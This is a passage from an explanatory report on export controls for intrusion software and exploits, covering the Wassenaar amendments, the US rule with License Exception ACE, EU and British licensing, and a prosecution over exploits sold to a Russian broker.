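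Part of this argument depended on a misreading of the list, which did not control exploits themselves, so a researcher could carry one across a border on a laptop. But a researcher who crosses a border to collaborate will want to explain the exploit, and the technology entry could cover the explanation. The prediction about official pressure was speculative, but vague rules do give officials more leverage, and few independent researchers can afford a lawyer to tell them whether the officials are interpreting the rules correctly.

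### The case for a narrow reading

Supporters of the controls believed the drafters had already dealt with most of these dangers. Privacy International pointed to the indirect structure of the entries, and Anderson gave a fuller defence in his March 2015 paper. He thought the controls would apply only to a small group of specialized surveillance products.

Anderson's argument relied on the term "specially designed". Under the Wassenaar definition, an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for its meeting the description in the control entry. A general tool that somebody happens to use for spying is less likely to qualify. Anderson also distinguished researching flaws from developing intrusion software, even where the researcher sells the results, and he listed "private exploitation research" among the activities that the controls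 did not cover. He relied on the exemption for publicly available software to protect common security tools.

Two months later BIS contradicted Anderson on both points. It named proprietary research on exploitation as controlled technology and proposed to withdraw the exception for mass-market software. Free tools that anyone could download remained outside the regulations because they counted as published software. By July, Anderson had joined Access, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and other groups in a joint comment, which Lichtenbaum and colleagues cite as an example of the serious concerns about the proposal.

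Anderson had shown that a government could apply the text narrowly, but he conceded that reading it to include standalone exploits would "stifle computer security research". The text did not require the narrow reading, so a researcher deciding whether to send an email could not rely on what the drafters probably meant.

The benefits of the controls were also uncertain. Bromley found in *Human rights, the European Union and dual-use export controls* that most surveillance companies appeared to have accepted the new rules, but that Gamma Group had reportedly moved its intrusion software work to offices in countries outside the Arrangement.

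### Withdrawal and the failed talks of 2016

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal after what Hinck calls a "deluge of comments" and sharp criticism from the House oversight committee. The rule never took effect, so the harms commenters described were predictions.

On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry associations that the United States would not implement the 2013 intrusion software controls. Lichtenbaum and colleagues report that she also committed the government to seeking the complete removal of the controls from the Wassenaar list. This was unusual, because the United States had agreed to them little more than two years earlier.

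It was also difficult, because the list changes only by consensus and the EU had already adopted the controls. The US delegation took technical experts from the security industry to the December 2016 talks but could not persuade the other states to accept the narrower language it wanted. According to Bromley, those states accepted "only minor adjustments".

One adjustment, the change to "command and control", answered a real complaint. Sandboxes communicate with malware but don't normally command it, so the new wording should have removed most of them from the controls. (Hinck lists this change under 2017, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's summary places it in 2016.) The entry on technology did not change, and explaining a flaw to a foreign company remained a problem.

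### The amendments of December 2017

Members of Congress from both parties urged the new Trump administration to keep negotiating. At the next plenary, the United States secured more of the changes it wanted. The states added a note to the software entry, 4.D.4, and two notes to the technology entry, 4.E.1.

The note to 4.D.4 concerns software updates, which can resemble intrusions because they arrive from outside and change how a program runs. Lichtenbaum and colleagues explain that the note exempts software for providing updates or upgrades if the owner or operator of the receiving system authorises them. The exemption does not cover software specially designed to update intrusion software or the platforms that control it, so FinFisher could not avoid the controls by describing a new version of FinSpy Agent as an update. Software that an engineer uses to patch an old power station at its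 owner's request is much more likely to qualify.

The first note to 4.E.1 matters more to researchers because it excludes technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The states defined both terms.

Vulnerability disclosure is the process of "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability to" the "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or of analysing it with them. The purpose must be "resolving the vulnerability".

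Cyber incident response means "exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with people who have the same kind of responsibility, to address the incident. If ransomware shuts down a hospital, for example, its security staff can tell a foreign response team how the attackers got in and how their software works. Because the definition covers only "necessary" information, the staff could not also pass on know-how about unrelated attacks.

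Both definitions depend on why the sender shares the information and who receives it, and neither limits how dangerous the information may be. A detailed explanation of how to take over every copy of a popular browser can qualify if it goes to the browser's maker to fix the flaw, while a much less dangerous explanation does not qualify if it goes to a broker who resells exploits.

The recipient can be someone other than the company that wrote the software, such as the volunteers responsible for fixing an open-source project or a national cyber security centre coordinating a fix that involves several companies. Neither definition mentions the recipient's country or excludes payment, so a researcher can claim a bug bounty from a foreign company and still be engaged in vulnerability disclosure.

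The words about analysing a vulnerability "with" somebody address Bratus's complaint about incomplete reports. They cover a long technical conversation in which the researcher explains the exploit and helps the maker's engineers find related flaws. They do not cover a conversation with a colleague who has no part in the repair, even if both hope their work will eventually make software safer. This limit is awkward for AI evaluations, where the immediate purpose is often to measure a model.

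### What the exclusion leaves controlled

The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) identifies the two entries to which the exclusion applies: 4.E.1.a (technology for the listed equipment and software) and 4.E.1.c (technology for developing intrusion software). Both concern knowledge, and the exclusion does not apply to the tools themselves under 4.A.5 and 4.D.4.

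The 2017 amendments let researchers share explanations abroad without a licence for disclosure and incident response, but a tool must still be exempt from 4.D.4 for another reason, such as being publicly available. Some early accounts missed this distinction. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who worked on the new text as a technical expert, welcomed the changes, and CyberScoop reported her as saying that researchers engaged in disclosure and incident response would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad.

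Suppose a researcher has found a flaw in a browser and has three unpublished things to send abroad. The international text treats them as follows, before any licence exception in national law:

| What she sends | To the browser's maker, for repair | To a foreign academic, to compare techniques |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of how to defeat ASLR and take control | Excluded from 4.E.1.c | 4.E.1.c can apply |
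| The working exploit | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| A program specially designed to generate such exploits | 4.D.4 applies | 4.D.4 applies |

The program in the last row is a tool for automatic exploit generation. Bratus and colleagues had particularly wanted to protect research in this area, but the 2017 amendments did little to help it. The program's developer can explain to the browser's maker how the program found and exploited the flaw, but can't rely on the exclusion to send the program itself.

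The second note to 4.E.1 preserves national authorities' right to "ascertain compliance" with the controls. An exporter who relies on the exclusion may therefore have to show that it applied. Since the definitions depend on purpose and recipient, the best evidence would probably be a record of whom the exporter contacted and what they were supposed to fix.

Security specialists mostly welcomed the result. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, approved of the changes but still thought it made sense for the Arrangement to cover digital weapons. Hinck was more cautious, saying that the new exemptions helped people share information but that it was unclear whether they helped legitimate security products that met the broad definition of intrusion software and were unrelated to disclosure or incident response.

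In 2018, BIS told exporters, "We have not decided on a next step yet", and listed further negotiations, a new rule and another round of comments as possibilities. That October it adopted the 2017 Wassenaar list without the intrusion software entries. It added them only in its *Information Security Controls* (2021), along with a new licence exception.

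## The 2021 US rule and its exception for authorized cybersecurity exports

The United States added the intrusion software controls to its regulations in October 2021, almost eight years after agreeing to them. BIS published them as an interim final rule, which can take effect without another draft but is still open to comment. It then postponed the effective date from January to 7 March 2022 to allow time for guidance, and issued a final version on 26 May 2022.

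The rule is much milder than the 2015 proposal. BIS dropped the presumption of refusal for zero-day exploits and created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets exporters send most controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence.

### The entries and where they apply

The American entries follow the Wassenaar wording as amended in 2016 and 2017, including its exemptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security added some new entries and extended some old ones:

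| Entry | What it covers | National security column |
|---|---|---|
| 4A005 | Equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software | 1 |
| 4D004 | Software specially designed or modified for the same purposes | 1 |
| 4D001.a | Software specially designed or modified to develop or produce 4A005 or 4D004 items | 1 |
| 4E001.a | Technology to develop, produce or use these items | 1 |
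| 4E001.c | Technology to develop intrusion software | 1 |
| 5A001.j | Systems for bulk surveillance of internet traffic on national or large regional networks | 2 |

BIS controls these items for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The national security control follows the first national security column of the Country Chart, which covers nearly every country, so a company that sends a 4D004 tool to Paris or Tokyo needs either a licence or an exception. BIS made the exceptions for low-value shipments and for trusted allies unavailable for these items.

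Britain, Australia and Canada are in a better position. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) removed the column 1 requirement for Britain and Australia in April 2024 as part of their AUKUS defence partnership with the United States. This gave them nearly the same treatment as Canada. BIS was mainly concerned with military equipment and satellites, but the change applies equally to the cyber entries. The chart in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738* has no X in the relevant columns for any of the three countries.

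An American company can therefore send a 4D004 tool to London without a licence and without meeting the conditions of ACE, unless the recipient or the end use triggers a separate prohibition. If the British recipient forwards the tool to Saudi Arabia, that is a reexport, and the usual licence requirement applies.

Hacking tools specially designed for military or intelligence use may come under the State Department's arms regulations instead of this system, because those regulations take precedence over the EAR.

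### Who can receive an item under ACE

Suppose an American security company has written a program that generates working exploits and wants to send unpublished copies to customers abroad. The program falls under 4D004, so it is one of the "cybersecurity items" eligible for ACE. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* lists the conditions. As of August 2026, their text had not changed since May 2022.

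Exporters can't use the exception for authorized cybersecurity exports (ACE) for exports to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, regardless of the customer, even if it is a hospital or wants to fix a security flaw.

For any other country, the company must find out whether the customer is a "government end user", meaning a national, regional or local body that provides any governmental function or service, or anyone acting on its behalf. The definition includes international governmental organisations, government-run research institutions, and utilities, transport companies and arms firms that a government wholly or partly owns. A government counts as partly owning a firm if it holds at least 25 per cent of the voting shares or has the right to appoint most of the board.

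Consultants and contractors can therefore be government end users while they work for a government. State universities may be too, because BIS includes public and higher education in its list of "less sensitive" government bodies. (The regulations also have a "more sensitive" list, which includes armed forces, intelligence agencies and police. The difference matters under the encryption rules but not under ACE.)

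A customer's government status matters only if the government is a Group D country's. A country is in Group D if it appears under any of five headings: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). The company can use ACE to send its program to a French ministry but not to a Chinese, Saudi or Pakistani one. The restriction depends on which government the customer serves, so it also covers a consultant in Paris who is working for a Saudi ministry.

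Private customers face a restriction only if they are in a D:1 or D:5 country, such as China or Russia, and there are exceptions even then. One is for a "favorable treatment cybersecurity end user", which means:

- a subsidiary of a US company
- a bank or other provider of financial services
- an insurance company
- a civil health or medical institution.

None of these counts as a government end user. Under this wording, a state-owned commercial bank in China could receive the exploit generator for general use, while a private Chinese software company could not. The exception for subsidiaries also addresses Iván Arce's complaint about transfers within a company.

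ACE also permits exports to private recipients in D:1 and D:5 countries for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. It is broader than the Wassenaar exemptions, which cover only technology, so the American company can send a Chinese software maker the exploit generator itself if the software maker needs it to understand and repair a flaw.

The results for different customers are:

| Country | Government end user | Private recipient |
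|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria | No | No |
| D:1 or D:5, such as China | No | Only for favoured organisations, vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Israel or Taiwan | Only for some police, court and incident response work | Yes |
| Outside Group D, such as France or Japan | Yes | Yes |

Russia and Belarus are harder to supply than the table suggests, because separate sanctions add licence requirements for every item on the control list.

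The restrictions on governments don't affect know-how that the 2017 notes removed from the control list. A researcher who explains a flaw to a Chinese government response team so that it can coordinate a fix isn't exporting a controlled item, so she doesn't need ACE. BIS confirmed in 2021 that this exclusion applies regardless of the type of recipient. She would need a licence to send the exploit generator as well.

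### What the sender knows about the recipient's plans

Even in an eligible country, a customer's intended use can rule out the exception. ACE is unavailable if the exporter "knows" or has "reason to know" that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or computer systems without permission from the owner, operator or administrator. That means reading, altering or blocking access to other people's data or machines without their consent.

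A penetration tester normally has such permission. A police force that secretly installs spyware on a suspect's phone doesn't have the owner's permission, and the condition doesn't mention court orders. An American company would therefore probably have to apply for a licence to sell police in France a program for controlling spyware, even though France is a close ally and the surveillance may be legal there. This condition is the part of ACE that best fits the human rights case for the 2013 controls.

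It doesn't apply in the same way to sales in Britain, because exporters there don't need to rely on the exception for authorized cybersecurity exports (ACE). However, some interception products come under older US controls on "surreptitious listening", which require a licence for every country and take priority over the cyber entries.

Commenters asked BIS to explain when an exporter has "reason to know" about unauthorised surveillance. BIS replied that the phrase means the same as "knowledge" elsewhere in the regulations, and referred them to its guidance on knowing one's customers, which applies to every kind of export. A company selling to a foreign security firm that does both authorised testing and spyware work would still have to judge how that customer was likely to use the tool.

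### Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus

Some American partners were in Group D when BIS wrote the rule, so ACE's restrictions would have prevented exporters from helping those partners' governments respond to cyber attacks. BIS therefore made limited exceptions for Group D countries that were also in A:6, and named Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Countries in A:6 receive more favourable treatment under some other licence exceptions.

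Exporters can use ACE to send any cybersecurity item to the national computer security incident response team of such a country, but only to respond to an incident, disclose a vulnerability, or support a criminal or civil investigation or prosecution of the incident.

Police and judicial bodies can receive only "digital artifacts", which are items found on a computer system that show activity connected with its use or compromise, such as an attack program left on a server. The artifacts must relate to an incident involving a system that one of the favoured organisations owns or runs, and they must be for an investigation or prosecution. If attackers break into a Taiwanese bank and an American response company finds their tools on the bank's servers, this provision lets the company give the Taiwanese police those tools, but not its own exploit generator.

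An error in BIS's 2021 text would have allowed exporters to send digital artifacts to anyone in these countries and any cybersecurity item to their police and courts. BIS corrected it in May 2022.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024) removed Cyprus from D:5, its only place in Group D, after the State Department suspended Cyprus's status as an arms-embargoed country. Cypriot government bodies no longer need special treatment and can now receive items under ACE on the same terms as French ones. Israel and Taiwan were still in Group D in the August 2026 version of the Bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*.

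Changes like this can widen ACE without any amendment to the exception itself. BIS removed the United Arab Emirates from Group D in July 2026, and *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) confirms that this makes more of ACE available there. An exporter can now use ACE to supply an Emirati ministry, provided there is no reason to expect unauthorised use. BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* removed Cambodia from D:5, but the country remains in Group D under another heading, so its government is still ineligible.

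### Foreign colleagues in the United States

ACE is less strict for foreigners who are already in the United States, because its restriction on private recipients in D:1 and D:5 countries doesn't apply to deemed exports.

A laboratory in San Francisco can therefore show a Chinese engineer on its staff the source code of a 4D004 tool without a licence. It would generally need a licence to email the same code to a private software company in Shanghai, unless the purpose was vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

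The other restrictions still apply. The laboratory can't use ACE to show the code to an Iranian, Cuban, North Korean or Syrian national, or to a visitor acting for the Chinese government. It also can't use ACE if it has reason to know that the engineer will use the code for unauthorised attacks.

This largely answers Bratus's complaint about discussions with his foreign graduate students. He could rely on ACE for most of these students, but he would have to consider their nationality and whether any of them was acting for a foreign government. A student on leave from a government laboratory could be a difficult case.

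### Tools that contain encryption

ACE does not apply to many commercial penetration testing tools, because they contain encryption and BIS already controlled them for that reason. Such a tool may encrypt traffic between the tester and the target, or crack passwords. If it meets the technical criteria in the encryption entries and its encryption is present and usable, it stays under those entries (usually 5D002) even if it also controls intrusion software. Exporters then use License Exception ENC, which has its own conditions.

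If the maker removes or securely disables the encryption, the same tool can move to 4D004 and become eligible for ACE. Parts of its source code can also be classified differently from the finished program. The code that encrypts messages comes under the encryption rules, while code for delivering an exploit can come under the cyber entries if it is exported separately.

ACE barred exports for unauthorised attacks, but ENC had no equivalent condition, so an exporter could have avoided the bar by adding encryption to a hacking tool. BIS closed this loophole in May 2022 (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022). Exporters now cannot use ENC for code-breaking products, network penetration tools, or automated products for analysing and responding to network vulnerabilities if they know or have reason to know that someone will use them for unauthorised attacks.

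BIS kept its encryption licence requirements for Britain and Australia in 2024, so a company can send an unencrypted 4D004 tool to Britain without a licence exception but may need the ENC exception for an encrypted version.

### BIS's answers on exploits, testing tools and training

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reading of the rule in *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs*, a set of 34 questions and answers. The FAQs predate the final rule and so use the old paragraph numbers, but most of their content still fits the current text.

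BIS kept its 2015 position that exploits themselves aren't controlled, even if unpublished. A researcher who sends one privately to a foreign software maker can now also include an explanation, if the aim is to fix the flaw. BIS classifies exploits as EAR99, although military ones may still come under the arms regulations.

Some programs are intrusion software but also do the job of a 4D004 delivery tool, such as a program that an attacker plants on one computer to deliver an exploit to the next. BIS treats these programs as intrusion software, which leaves them uncontrolled. Sophisticated malware can therefore be easier to export than a simpler tool that stays on the attacker's own machine.

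The agency no longer wanted to see companies' zero-day exploits. It said it wouldn't ask for technical details of exploitable flaws because the rule covered neither exploits nor information about discovering a flaw.

BIS classifies penetration testing tools by what they do. It controls tools specially designed to launch exploits or other malware that meets the definition of intrusion software. It excludes port scanners, which look for open connections, and packet sniffers, which record network traffic. It also excludes vulnerability scanners that find flaws without exploiting them.

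One of these answers is hard to reconcile with the regulation. BIS said that a testing tool "not designed to avoid detection" by monitoring tools would not be controlled, but software can also meet the definition of intrusion software by defeating protective countermeasures. A tool that does not try to hide from antivirus software could still deliver an exploit that gets around address randomisation, so its maker would be unwise to rely on this answer alone. The answer also quotes the outdated phrase "communication with" intrusion software.

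Whether a tester needs a license also depends on where and how she uses the tool. If she runs it from a server in the United States against a client's network abroad, she isn't exporting it. Running it on the client's machines isn't necessarily an export either, but downloading it to the client's network first could be. A separate exception for tools of the trade usually lets her carry the tool abroad on her laptop for a temporary job.

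BIS left more training free of controls than the definition of vulnerability disclosure might suggest. A public university course on penetration testing is outside the regulations if it is open to anyone through a catalogue. Private exercises in which one team attacks a network and another defends it can qualify for the disclosure and incident response exemptions if the purpose is to find and fix flaws or practise responding to incidents. Training a foreign organisation to exploit a particular flaw for offensive operations does not qualify.

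Whether a private company's training event needs a licence can depend on who attends. BIS considered an American security specialist who planned to train the incident responders of a corporate partner in a D:1 country. Several officials of that country's government were also expected to attend, along with technical experts who advised it. The specialist could rely on ACE to train the partner's own staff, but BIS said she needed a licence because the officials and their consultants would be there.

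### Objections to the rule and BIS's replies

BIS received 12 comments on the interim rule, compared with almost 300 on the 2015 proposal. BIS published its replies in the Federal Register (2022). Most commenters accepted that there would be controls and asked for changes to their scope or wording.

The most important complaint was that the definitions of vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response were too narrow. Researchers also share information about flaws when they aren't working to fix a specific flaw, for instance to compare techniques or prepare for future attacks. One commenter suggested that BIS either confirm that the exemptions cover routine sharing of exploits for security purposes or extend the fundamental research exclusion to transfers of exploit information.

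BIS declined to change the rule, arguing that many of these exchanges weren't controlled. Researchers can, for example, describe attackers' tactics or name products that contain flaws. BIS also points researchers to the fundamental research exclusion in its published answers.

This reply covers ordinary warnings but not a detailed, unpublished explanation of how to build an exploit, which can still be controlled technology if the recipient isn't responsible for fixing the flaw. The problem is much smaller than it was in 2015 because ACE lets an American send the explanation to a private researcher in France, Israel or India without a licence. It remains a problem for research with private colleagues in China and with government institutions throughout Group D.

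Another commenter objected to the words "acting on behalf of" in the definition of a government end user. The commenter said companies would have to check whether foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters had government connections before communicating with them, which could discourage cooperation. BIS agreed that some checks would be necessary but kept the wording, because Group D governments could otherwise obtain cybersecurity items through intermediaries.

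Without this wording, a ministry could avoid the restriction by asking a contractor to order the tool. However, a company may be unable to tell whether a bug hunter is acting for a government, because it may know them only through an online account and any government contract may be confidential. The rule doesn't require certainty, but it leaves the company to decide how much checking is enough.

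BIS was more willing to clarify who counted as part of a government. It added the list of examples and the 25 per cent ownership test after commenters called the definition vague. It also narrowed which arms companies count as government end users. The 2021 text included companies that make or distribute items on the Wassenaar munitions list, with no ownership condition, while the final version requires some government ownership or control.

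Several commenters complained that the rule was hard to follow, particularly because of its double negatives. BIS reorganised the restrictions, but the exception's opening paragraph still cites paragraph (c)(4) for the condition on unauthorised use, which is now in (c)(5).

BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 170 more licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and BIS answered that nobody had supplied a better figure. But BIS's figure covered only the half hour or so needed to complete each application, at $30 an hour. It left out the time needed to work out whether this complex rule controlled an item, whether a customer had government links, and whether ACE applied.

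The law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argues that ACE depends so heavily on the facts of each case that it is useful for only a narrow subset of exports. ACE does depend heavily on the facts, but the conclusion seems too strong, because most private recipients outside D:1 and D:5 countries are eligible. For the wholly new entries, BIS expected about 1,010 shipments a year to qualify for ACE and only 50 to need a licence. These estimates were rough, since BIS had no export records for those entries and extrapolated from the wider trade in telecommunications and computing services.

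### The Peter Williams case

A prominent US prosecution over exploits sold abroad relied on a different law. In October 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian former general manager at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to selling his employer's secrets to a Russian broker. CyberScoop identified his workplace as Trenchant, a cybersecurity unit of L3Harris.

Williams stole at least eight exploit components over three years. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, the company had intended to sell them only to the US government and select allies. He sent them to the broker through encrypted channels, under written contracts for an initial payment and further payments for support. The broker advertised itself as a reseller of exploits to customers including the Russian government.

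A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison in February 2026. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the contractor's loss at $35 million and quotes the US attorney saying the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams also had to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house, watches and other property.

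The offences were two counts of theft of trade secrets. Neither of the department's announcements mentions a charge under the 2021 entries or any other export control, although a lawyer from its Counterintelligence and Export Control Section worked on the case.

The department didn't explain this choice, but a charge under the cyber entries could have been difficult to prove. BIS doesn't count exploits as cybersecurity items, so prosecutors might have had to show that the components were delivery or control tools, or that Williams's support included controlled know-how. If the components were built for military or intelligence use, the arms regulations might have applied instead. Prosecutors didn't need to settle any of these questions to prove theft of trade secrets.

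Prosecutors could charge Williams with stealing trade secrets only because Williams was selling someone else's work. They would need another law to charge a company that sold its own exploits to the same broker. Sanctions law is now one possibility, because the Treasury sanctioned the broker on the day Williams was sentenced.

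## European and British controls and their enforcement

The European Union added the intrusion software entries to its dual-use list in 2014, about seven years before the United States, but never wrote an exception like ACE. European exporters rely on exemptions in the control text and on general authorisations, which are standing permissions for many kinds of dual-use items. Britain inherited this system as a member state and now runs its own version.

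### The entries in EU law

The current EU law is Regulation (EU) 2021/821, usually called the dual-use regulation. It applies directly in every member state, including Cyprus, which is not in the Wassenaar Arrangement. National authorities issue the licences and prosecute violations. The control list, Annex I, uses the same codes for intrusion software as the American list: 4A005 for equipment, 4D004 for software, and 4E001.a and 4E001.c for technology. The exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response are also the same.

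The main official guidance, the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), confirms that the entries do not control intrusion software itself. The controls are also "not meant to affect" researchers and companies that share information about intrusion software to fix a flaw before it becomes public. But exporting a listed item requires a licence even when the purpose is good. A penetration tester exporting a 4D004 tool needs a licence just as a spyware company does, though the tester is more likely to get one.

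So far this resembles the American position that exploits are not controlled, but some European governments disagree. Bromley and Brockmann (2026) interviewed officials and companies for *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, a SIPRI report funded by the British Foreign Office. One official told them that the entries cover exploits unless the exploits are connected with vulnerability disclosure. A company that develops exploits for use in spyware also said that its exports were controlled.

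The wording favours the Council's reading for an exploit on its own. The official's view is easier to defend when a company sells an exploit to get spyware onto a phone, because the exploit is then arguably software for the "delivery" of intrusion software. BIS does not control a program that is both intrusion software and software for delivering it, but European authorities don't have to agree. An evaluator's exploit that only opens the calculator delivers nothing, so it should be less likely to be controlled. If the official is right, though, two laboratories exchanging exploits to compare their models would need a licence, since neither is fixing the flaw.

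Few exporters apply for licences under these entries. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) compiles EU figures showing between 7 and 25 licences or applications a year from 2015 to 2022. Member states refused 13 applications in 2017. Only 14 of the 27 states supplied data for 2022, and the figures don't show which products were involved. The paper finds indications that some governments apply the entries to advanced penetration testing tools and exploits as well as spyware.

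### Transfers inside the EU and exports to allies

Sending an item from one member state to another requires a licence only if the item is in Annex IV, a shorter list of especially sensitive goods and technology. The intrusion software entries are not in Annex IV, so a company in Paris can send an unpublished exploit generator to a partner in Berlin without a licence. A member state can still require a licence if the sender knows that the item's final destination is outside the EU.

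Spyware companies also benefit from this freedom. A European Parliament inquiry found that governments had used spyware inside the EU without proper checks, in some cases against political opponents. Bromley and Maletta recommend moving more surveillance tools into Annex IV. If the EU moved 4D004 and 4E001.c there, researchers in Paris and Berlin would also need licences to exchange tools and know-how that they can now share freely.

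For exports to close allies, the most useful permission is Union General Export Authorisation EU001. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, it is valid for the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein. EU001 covers everything in Annex I except the items listed in Section I of Annex II.

EU001 probably covers the intrusion software entries. Its exclusions are for the most sensitive items, and the EU does not class intrusion software tools among them for its own internal transfers. In the FinFisher case, the Munich prosecutors described the company's difficulty as supplying customers in "non-EU001 countries" (statement reported in WorldECR, 2023), which suggests that exports to EU001 countries were not the problem. An exporter should still check Section I for the exact code before relying on EU001, because an added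 entry there would remove the permission.

EU007 is a newer authorisation for sending software and technology to other companies in the same group. It appears to respond to the complaint American multinationals made in 2015, but according to Steptoe's *Revised EU dual-use regulation to enter into force*, it covers only "specified software and technology" and only certain destinations. It does not cover equipment, so it can't be used for 4A005. The contents list of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) shows that EU007 shares the exclusions in Section I and also has its own description of eligible items. A tool that qualifies for EU001 may therefore not qualify for EU007, and a company can't assume that EU007 allows it to send 4D004 software to a subsidiary in, say, Singapore.

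If no general authorisation fits, the exporter must apply to its national authority for an individual or a global licence. Each is issued to one exporter and normally lasts up to two years. An individual licence covers one recipient, while a global licence can cover several recipients or countries, which makes it much more useful to a company with many customers.

When the recipient is an army, a police force or a similar body, the licensing authority must consider the risk that the recipient will use the item for repression. Since April 2025, the EU's criteria have required states to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that an item might "facilitate" serious human rights violations, not only if it might be used to commit them. The broader wording makes the criteria easier to apply to spyware, which doesn't itself detain or torture anyone. But Bromley and Brockmann point out that exports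 to private companies may escape this assessment, even if the companies hack for a government.

### Foreign colleagues, training and remote access

The biggest difference from American law is that the EU has no general rule on deemed exports, which are disclosures of controlled technology to foreigners who are already in the country. An engineer in Paris who shows a Chinese colleague at the next desk how to defeat a browser's protections has not exported anything, but she would be exporting if she explained it to him by phone after he had gone home to Shanghai. The test is where the recipient is, and his nationality is irrelevant unless sanctions apply to him.

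The regulation's separate rule on technical assistance is its closest equivalent to a deemed-export rule. It can apply to help given inside the EU to a visitor who lives elsewhere, but only if the item concerned is connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Ordinary security research would rarely meet that condition.

Help given to people abroad can also be controlled, because the definition of technology includes technical assistance such as training, working knowledge and consulting. Teaching a foreign police force to operate spyware control equipment can therefore need a licence even if the trainer brings no software. Bromley and Brockmann note that routine technical support is not covered. This is a significant gap because a spyware customer may depend on its supplier for years after the sale. Germany partly closed it in 2015 with a national control on technical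 support for surveillance tools that had already been exported. The EU regulation has no equivalent control.

The rules on remote access are less settled. Suppose a laboratory runs a controlled tool on a server in Dublin and lets an evaluator in Singapore use it through a browser. She can do everything with it that she could do with a downloaded copy. European governments disagree about whether this is an export, and about who the exporter would be if it is. Germany and the Netherlands have published guidance on cloud storage and intangible transfers, but many other states have not. In March 2026 the EU was still working on common guidelines. Until those are published, the laboratory needs an answer from the authority in its own country, because an answer from the German authority, for example, would not bind the Irish one.

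### The control on unlisted surveillance tools

Article 5 of the regulation extends licensing to some cyber-surveillance items not listed in Annex I. These are specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

Article 5 can apply to spyware such as FinSpy, which the 2013 entries do not cover, because FinSpy's main purpose is covert surveillance and the Council of the European Union gives intrusion software as an example of an item that extracts data from a system.

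An exporter needs a licence if the national authority tells it that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter learns of such an intention from its own checks, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

The guidelines define "aware" as having positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so a theoretical risk is not enough. But an exporter must take steps to find out whether misuse is intended, and can't protect itself by avoiding the question. Warning signs include advertising that promotes the product for covert surveillance, reports that a customer has abused a similar product, and a buyer with obvious links to a repressive government.

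Most of what an AI evaluation produces would fall outside Article 5. An item is "specially designed" only if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance of people, and the guidelines generally exclude network security products. An agent harness built to measure how well a model attacks a simulated company would not qualify just because somebody could adapt it to spy on people. A laboratory that adapted it for a police customer would find it harder to argue that Article 5 does not apply.

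In March 2026, Bromley and Brockmann found no reports of a member state notifying an exporter under the main Article 5 procedure, or of a company notifying the authorities itself. They suggest that the procedure's narrow wording may be one reason. Bromley and Maletta report that by October 2024 five member states had adopted automatic licensing requirements under a separate paragraph of the article.

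Member states can also add items to their own national lists for reasons of public security or human rights. A government could use this power to control exploits themselves without waiting for the Wassenaar states to agree.

### British law since Brexit

British controls are based on the Export Control Act 2002, the Export Control Order 2008 and a retained version of the EU's previous dual-use regulation, according to Global Sanctions' *Export Controls*. The government publishes a consolidated list of military and dual-use items, which includes the Wassenaar intrusion software entries. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) handles licences.

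Emailing controlled software or technology from London to someone abroad counts as a transfer and needs the same permission as carrying it there on a disk. As in the EU, explaining it to a foreign colleague in a London office generally needs no permission. The main exception is knowledge connected with weapons of mass destruction.

Leaving the EU turned a message from London to Paris into an export. Northern Ireland still follows EU export control law, although items can move from there to Great Britain without a licence. The ordinary routes for a 4D004 tool now look like this:

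| Route | Position |
|---|---|
| France to Germany | No licence |
| France to Britain or the United States | EU001 probably covers it |
| Great Britain to the United States | The retained British version of EU001 probably covers it |
| Great Britain to France | Controlled, but an open general licence may cover it |
| Northern Ireland to Great Britain | No licence |

The third row depends on a text that predates the current EU regulation. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (European Commission, 2020), which is on the British statute website, contains a version of EU001 that covers all of Annex I except the items listed in Annex IIg. That version's destinations include the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia. EU007 did not exist when Britain left the EU, so it is not part of the retained law.

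Britain has an open general licence for exporting dual-use items to the EU. It works much like an EU general authorisation, with its own exclusions and conditions. The exporter must check its code against them and keep records, because the ECJU audits holders of open licences. Fieldfisher's *Updated UK guidance on export controls* explains that an exporter who finds no suitable open general licence must apply for an individual one, either for a particular transaction or in a more flexible "open" form.

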